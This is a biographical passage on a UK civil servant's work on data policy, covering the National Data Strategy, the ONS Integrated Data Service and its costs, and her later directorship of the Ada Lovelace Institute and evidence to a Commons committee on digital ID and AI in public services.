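The government responded to these worries with the responsibility pillar and a commitment to high standards of data protection. The regulator, the Information Commissioner, supported the missions and pillars in the ICO's response. But medConfidential saw a conflict of interest in DCMS both promoting the use of data and sponsoring the regulator, and it wanted the Ministry of Justice to take over as sponsor. In 2021 ministers instead began recruiting a new commissioner who would help people use data for economic and social goals as well as protecting privacy.

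Privacy campaigners did at least have access to the process. The Open Rights Group's *Consultation response to the National Data Strategy* thanked DCMS, the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Open Data Institute for consulting the group and taking its comments on board. medConfidential asked how DCMS would reach the people most likely to suffer from bad uses of data. Neither the 2019 roundtables nor a written consultation was a good way to find them.

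### What the Ada Lovelace Institute said

The Ada Lovelace Institute, which Marcus now directs, responded to the consultation. In *Delivering responsible data through the National Data Strategy*, it supported the aim of using data responsibly and asked how the government would put its principles into practice.

To inform its response, the Ada Lovelace Institute ran workshops with the Open Data Institute, the Institute for Government, the Royal Statistical Society and the Centre for Public Data. Two DCMS officials, including Phil Earl, were among the speakers. *Getting data right* (2020), the resulting Open Data Institute report, summarises what participants said, so it is a less direct guide to the Ada Lovelace Institute's own position.

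The Ada Lovelace Institute led the session on responsibility. Participants welcomed the promise to be more open about algorithms that help officials make decisions, but warned that transparency does not guarantee accountability, because a person may learn that a council used an algorithm to assess them and still have no way to challenge the result. Participants suggested public registers like those in Amsterdam and Helsinki, which list the algorithms a city uses and the data behind them. They also proposed a single published assessment of each system's effects on privacy, equality and human rights. They wanted "better data rather than more data", because poor data is expensive to keep and leads to poor decisions.

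They were also unhappy with the government's plans for involving the public. DCMS had promised a national campaign on the benefits of using government data, but participants could not see how it would give citizens any influence over decisions. Marcus had warned community workers in 2014 that consultation without action damages trust, and a campaign that only tells people about the benefits does not consult them at all.

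### From the 2021 response to 2026

The government published its response to the consultation on 18 May 2021 and kept the five missions. DCMS's *National Data Strategy Forum launched* reported that respondents "overwhelmingly agreed" that the strategy was an appropriate framework. Such agreement was easy to get because the framework was so general. Even the Tony Blair Institute had called many of the goals uncontroversial.

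The new forum, with members from industry, privacy groups and academia, was to help carry out the strategy. Its chairs were the data minister, John Whittingdale, and Sue Daley of techUK, the technology industry's trade body. DCMS said the forum would help make the UK "the world's number one data destination". Lord Holmes, who co-chaired a parliamentary group on data, welcomed the response but told Policy Connect that the debate needed "far more public engagement".

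The Office for National Statistics had already trained almost 700 public sector analysts, more than its target. The government had also created a Central Digital and Data Office to lead on technology and data across departments, which partly met the demand for stronger leadership.

The chief data officer post took longer to fill. Lindsay Mason took the job temporarily in June 2025 and was responsible for coordinating the government's data strategy (Computer Weekly, 2025). By December, Aimee Smith, from the Metropolitan Police, had started as the permanent appointee, according to *New government chief data officer appointed* (Trendall, 2025). Her duties include leading a Government Digital Service data strategy to improve data maturity.

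That is the nearest thing to a successor to Marcus's strategy, but it is narrower. It deals with the government's own data, which is roughly where the Tony Blair Institute had wanted to start. Work on the wider economy continues separately and includes £36 million for Smart Data schemes, which let customers tell one company to pass their data to another. DCMS had asked about these schemes in the 2020 consultation.

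Responsibility for the government's data work has kept moving between departments. By 2025 the Government Digital Service was part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. In 2026 the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, decided to abolish that department and moved the service to DCMS, according to *DCMS perm sec Susannah Storey becomes head of digital and data profession* (Markson, 2026). This fourth move since 2018 returned the work to the ministry where Marcus wrote her strategy. Changing the department in charge every two or three years makes a long-term plan hard to carry out.

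## Later government posts and appointment to the Ada Lovelace Institute

Marcus moved between departments several times, as did the government's data work. After DCMS she held posts at the Cabinet Office, the Office for National Statistics (ONS) and the Department for Levelling Up, Housing and Communities (DLUHC). In the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Digital centre of Government* (2025), the transcript of a Commons hearing, she said she had been in government from 2018 to 2023. She was still at DCMS in October 2020, so she held all three later posts in little more than three years, which makes it hard to tell which results were hers.

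### Civil service reform

Marcus was Head of Engagement for Civil Service Reform at the Cabinet Office, which coordinates the work of other departments. The UK Government's *Declaration on Government Reform* (2021), a joint commitment by the Cabinet and the permanent secretaries who run departments, sets out the aims of the reform. These were to put the right people in the right jobs, modernise how government operates, evaluate more objectively what was working, have ministers and officials work as one team, and have central government work more closely with outside institutions.

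The reformers collected ideas from civil servants through surveys, events and workshops. This work would fit the title of Marcus's post, but her biographies don't describe what she did in it. *Modernisation and Reform*, the Cabinet Office's page on the programme, lists later measures such as £12 million for 16 projects to test and evaluate new approaches. Marcus may have left before some of these measures began.

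### How the Integrated Data Service works

At the ONS, Marcus was deputy director for the strategy of the Integrated Data Service, which the government was relying on to carry out part of the National Data Strategy. The service was meant to let approved analysts combine records from different departments. For example, an analyst studying whether a type of surgery helps patients return to work would need both hospital records of who had the operation and tax records of who later had a job, which are held by different bodies.

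The service's matching software removes identifying details from the dataset a department supplies and adds ONS identifiers, according to Think Digital Partners' *The Integrated Data Service* (2023). If a patient has the same identifier in both datasets, the analyst can connect the operation to the later job without seeing the patient's name.

A record with the names removed may still identify someone through a combination of a rare illness, a small town and an unusual job, so the ONS also limited who could use the data and where. Analysts needed accreditation and had to work in a "trusted research environment", a secure system where they could study records without taking copies away. The ONS already ran one, the Secure Research Service, which had held such data for over 15 years, according to the ONS's *Introducing the Integrated Data Service*. The new platform would be in the cloud, and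 the ONS aimed to let analysts link any dataset on it to any other, according to its *Important update about the transition from the Secure Research Service*.

The service passed an early government assessment in September 2021 (Central Digital & Data Office, *Integrated data service*, 2021) and gained accreditation under the Digital Economy Act in September 2023, after Marcus had left. In July 2023, Horton's *Transforming data usage across government* introduced Dominic Hale as the service's deputy director of strategy.

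### What went wrong

The programme spent £223.7 million between April 2020 and March 2025. The ONS (2025) said in response to a freedom of information request that 205 analysts had used the service by July 2025. Of these, 105 worked for the ONS, 80 came from other departments and 20 came from outside government.

That is more than £1 million per user, though the figure is somewhat unfair. In a letter reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Office for National Statistics* (2025), the National Statistician, Sir Ian Diamond, said most of the money had gone on infrastructure that the ONS also used for other work. He put the cost at about £4,645 per user per year once the service was fully running. That estimate covered only running costs and depends on the number of users.

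The programme's official delivery rating was "red". Diamond attributed this mainly to the difficulty of getting permission from the departments that owned the data. Better software does little to change those departments' incentives. As with cleaning up data, the benefit of sharing it may go to another department, and the department that shares it takes the blame for any leak.

Sir Robert Devereux reported in the UK Statistics Authority's *Programme Delivery*, part of his 2025 review of the ONS, that several people inside and outside the ONS thought the programme had initially been "high handed" with those departments. In their view, it had essentially demanded data and played down the departments' concerns, including those about security. He called it the organisation's most difficult programme. Its benefits were very low relative to its costs, and few government analysts outside the ONS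 used it. The case for building it had rested partly on an urgent need to replace the Secure Research Service, yet the ONS was now running both.

Devereux also credited the programme with some ground-breaking links between datasets. The ONS could now assess how different types of surgery affected patients' chances of returning to work, so the method worked where departments supplied the data.

Marcus's share of the responsibility is unclear. The programme had spent about £110 million by March 2023, roughly half of the eventual total, and the early period that Devereux's interviewees criticised may have overlapped with her time there. But Devereux described the programme as a whole, and Marcus's biographies do not record what strategy she proposed or how much of it her superiors accepted.

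The ONS stopped accepting new applications for external research in July 2025, according to ADR UK's *ONS shares an update on the future of the Secure Research Service* (2025). It then closed the programme and kept the technology for its own economic and population statistics. The older Secure Research Service continues. This and other cutbacks let the ONS move about 150 skilled roles to improving its surveys and economic statistics, whose quality had suffered. In the November 2025 speech *DataIQ World Congress*, an ONS director general said that by 2022 the organisation had been doing "too much, too quickly and on too many fronts".

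The decision made sense for the ONS but had drawbacks for other parts of government. Emma Rourke of the ONS told MPs in August 2025 that the office had declined seven project applications that could have supported the government's aims on employment, health, crime and the economy. She called linked data "a highly valuable and underutilised asset", and said the ONS was discussing whether the planned National Data Library could take over some of the work. Otherwise, outside analysts would get access only in exceptional cases.

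### Data partnerships with mayors

Marcus's last civil service post was Deputy Director for Advanced Analytics and Local Capabilities in DLUHC's Spatial Data Unit. Tom Smith, the chief data officer, presented the unit in UKAuthority's *Levelling up and the spatial data unit* as a way to change how central government gathers, stores and uses local data. "Levelling up", the government's policy of reducing inequality between regions, required local figures because a department may know what it spends nationally without knowing how much reaches each town.

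Marcus led efforts to get policymakers and services to use data and analysis, according to the Nuffield Foundation. She also oversaw the department's support for data skills in local areas, including developing partnerships with mayoral combined authorities (groups of councils that work together under an elected mayor).

The department developed a set of data partnership principles with the Greater Manchester and West Midlands authorities, as part of devolution deals that gave the two areas more powers. Highways Magazine describes them as rules for sharing data legally, safely and securely between central government and the authorities. Writing the rules with the authorities was very different from the approach Devereux's interviewees had criticised at the ONS, and it gave the authorities a reason to cooperate. There is no record of how much of the drafting Marcus did herself.

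The work continued after her post ended and after DLUHC became the Ministry of Housing, Communities and Local Government (MHCLG) in 2024. In 2025 the ministry convened a Mayoral Data Council of senior data staff from the mayors' authorities, according to MHCLG's *Introducing the Mayoral Data Council* (2025). One of the council's jobs is to refine the principles and put them into practice.

Progress has been slow. The Government Digital Service's *Supporting devolution through digital, data and AI* (2026) describes officials still holding workshops on "blocked data journeys" in September 2026 and working towards reusable data-sharing agreements. Without such agreements, an authority that wants data from five departments may have to negotiate five separate contracts, and a neighbouring authority may have to do the same.

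### The Ada Lovelace Institute

The Ada Lovelace Institute, which the Nuffield Foundation created in 2018, is named after the nineteenth-century mathematician many regard as the first computer programmer. As a research institute and "deliberative body", it publishes studies and brings members of the public together to learn about a technology and discuss how it should be used.

The institute is independent of the government and of the companies whose products it studies, but not of the Nuffield Foundation, which funds it and appoints its director, chair and Oversight Board members. The board is responsible for the institute's strategy and long-term survival. People with links to government or industry can still hold these posts. Dame Wendy Hall, who began a three-year term as chair in June 2020, had co-chaired the government's 2017 review of AI and sat on a council that advised ministers,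 according to the University of Southampton's *Professor Dame Wendy Hall appointed Chair of the Ada Lovelace Institute* (2020). In a single round of appointments, Nuffield added an Edinburgh University philosopher, a research director at Google DeepMind and the head of responsible AI at the consultancy Accenture, according to the Centre for Technomoral Futures' *Professor Shannon Vallor appointed to Oversight Board of the Ada Lovelace Institute*.

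This arrangement can be useful because people who have built AI systems or written policy know things that outsiders don't. But they may also go easy on former colleagues or current employers. Charitable funding reduces that risk, though it can't remove it, because the institute doesn't need a government contract or a technology company's donation to pay its staff. A better test of its independence is whether it criticises the organisations its people come from.

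### The 2024 succession

Marcus was the institute's second permanent director. The first was Carly Kind, a human rights lawyer, who started on 15 July 2019 and left in February 2024 to become Australia's Privacy Commissioner, according to the Nuffield Foundation's *Carly Kind will step down as Director of the Ada Lovelace Institute*. Francine Bennett, a data scientist and founding board member, then served as interim director. She had already filled in for Kind in 2023, as the Ada Lovelace Institute announced in *Francine Bennett to step in as Interim Director* (2023).

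On 2 April 2024 the foundation announced that it had chosen Marcus after an open recruitment process. She was to start in June, when Bennett would return to the board. Marcus took over from Bennett and became the first permanent director since Kind.

The Nuffield Foundation cited her leadership roles in government and charities and her academic background in human rights. Its chief executive, Tim Gardam, stressed her "experience inside and outside government". Bennett thought this range would help her make sense of the many perspectives the institute tries to represent. These reasons match her record, since she had collected data on people's doorsteps and from reluctant councils, and had worked in the departments that decide how such data is used.

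Marcus said she valued the institute's "independence, rigour and interdisciplinarity", its commitment to public participation, and its work with industry, government, civil society and academia.

### Outside roles and statements as director

Marcus is still director, and London Tech Week listed her under that title for a session on safe and ethical AI in June 2026. She also sits on the programme board of Smart Data Research UK, a publicly funded programme that helps researchers use data people generate in daily life, such as through apps and shopping. When Nuffield appointed her, she was a trustee of Samaritans, which runs a helpline for people in distress. The Ada Lovelace Institute still described her as a trustee in late 2025, but later biographies at London Tech Week and the International Growth Centre use the past tense, so the role seems to have ended by June 2026.

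Marcus drew heavily on her years in government when she gave evidence to the Commons science committee on 14 October 2025. Ministers had just announced a compulsory digital identity scheme for people proving their right to work. The Conservative MP Kit Malthouse feared such a scheme would let the state combine its own records with those of supermarkets and phone companies. Marcus answered that, in her experience, there were "real problems at the moment with linking Government datasets", so this would not be her first worry.

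She had good grounds for saying so, given what had happened at the ONS that summer. But incompetence is a poor safeguard, because a later government might overcome it. Marcus wanted protections for privacy and other rights designed in from the start, since it is easy to find new uses for an identity system once it exists. Poor linking also harms the public. When another MP described dying people having to report their diagnosis to one public body after another, Marcus recalled the government's ambition for a "Tell Us Once" service and agreed that it did not work.

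She also argued that good regulation is not enough to win public trust. She had worked in government during the pandemic, when the case for using personal data was unusually strong and, in her view, Britain had some of the best oversight of the technologies involved. Trust still fluctuated, and people from ethnic minorities were much more worried about how officials would use their data. She reasoned that people would be at least as nervous about an identity scheme in normal times. The government dropped the compulsory element in January 2026 after protests from privacy campaigners, according to Computer Weekly. A spokesperson for Andy Burnham later reportedly said the scheme would end.

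Her sharpest criticism concerned AI in public services. A trial of Microsoft's Copilot assistant with 20,000 civil servants had produced a claim that it saved each of them about 20 minutes a day. Marcus pointed out that the figure relied entirely on users' own reports. She preferred a smaller evaluation by the Department for Business and Trade, in which researchers also watched people work. It found that Copilot helped with some tasks but made others, including data analysis, worse, and that saving time did not clearly make people more productive.

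Self-reports are weak evidence, so the true saving is unknown, but not necessarily zero. Both trials tested assistants that are now at least a year old, so they are a poor guide to what newer ones can do. Another of her examples will probably stay relevant for longer. While helping a council evaluate a tool that transcribes conversations, the institute found that the tool had invented an episode of suicidal intent for one of the council's clients. The average time saved does not measure errors like this, however much it improves.

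Marcus then told the committee that many pilots are built on top of a service and leave its old IT and unsuitable data unchanged. "We cannot forget about the plumbing," she said. Civil society groups had also used the word "plumbing" in their 2019 open letter to her and others. Her point applies however capable the AI is, because even a model that can read a housing file perfectly cannot help a council officer if it cannot access the system that holds the file.

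In May 2026 the technology department closed some of its internal AI pilots to speed up the replacement of outdated systems, which it called "our most urgent task", according to Global Government Forum's *UK closes AI pilots amid ‘strategic changes’ to prioritise legacy tech overhaul* (2026). The minister, Ian Murray, explained the change in a letter to the committee that had questioned Marcus. Both she and Nick Davies of the Institute for Government had raised the problem at the committee's hearing. Davies said that AI tools often depend on good data that the public sector does not have, and that staff might gain more from working wi-fi and a laptop that starts quickly.
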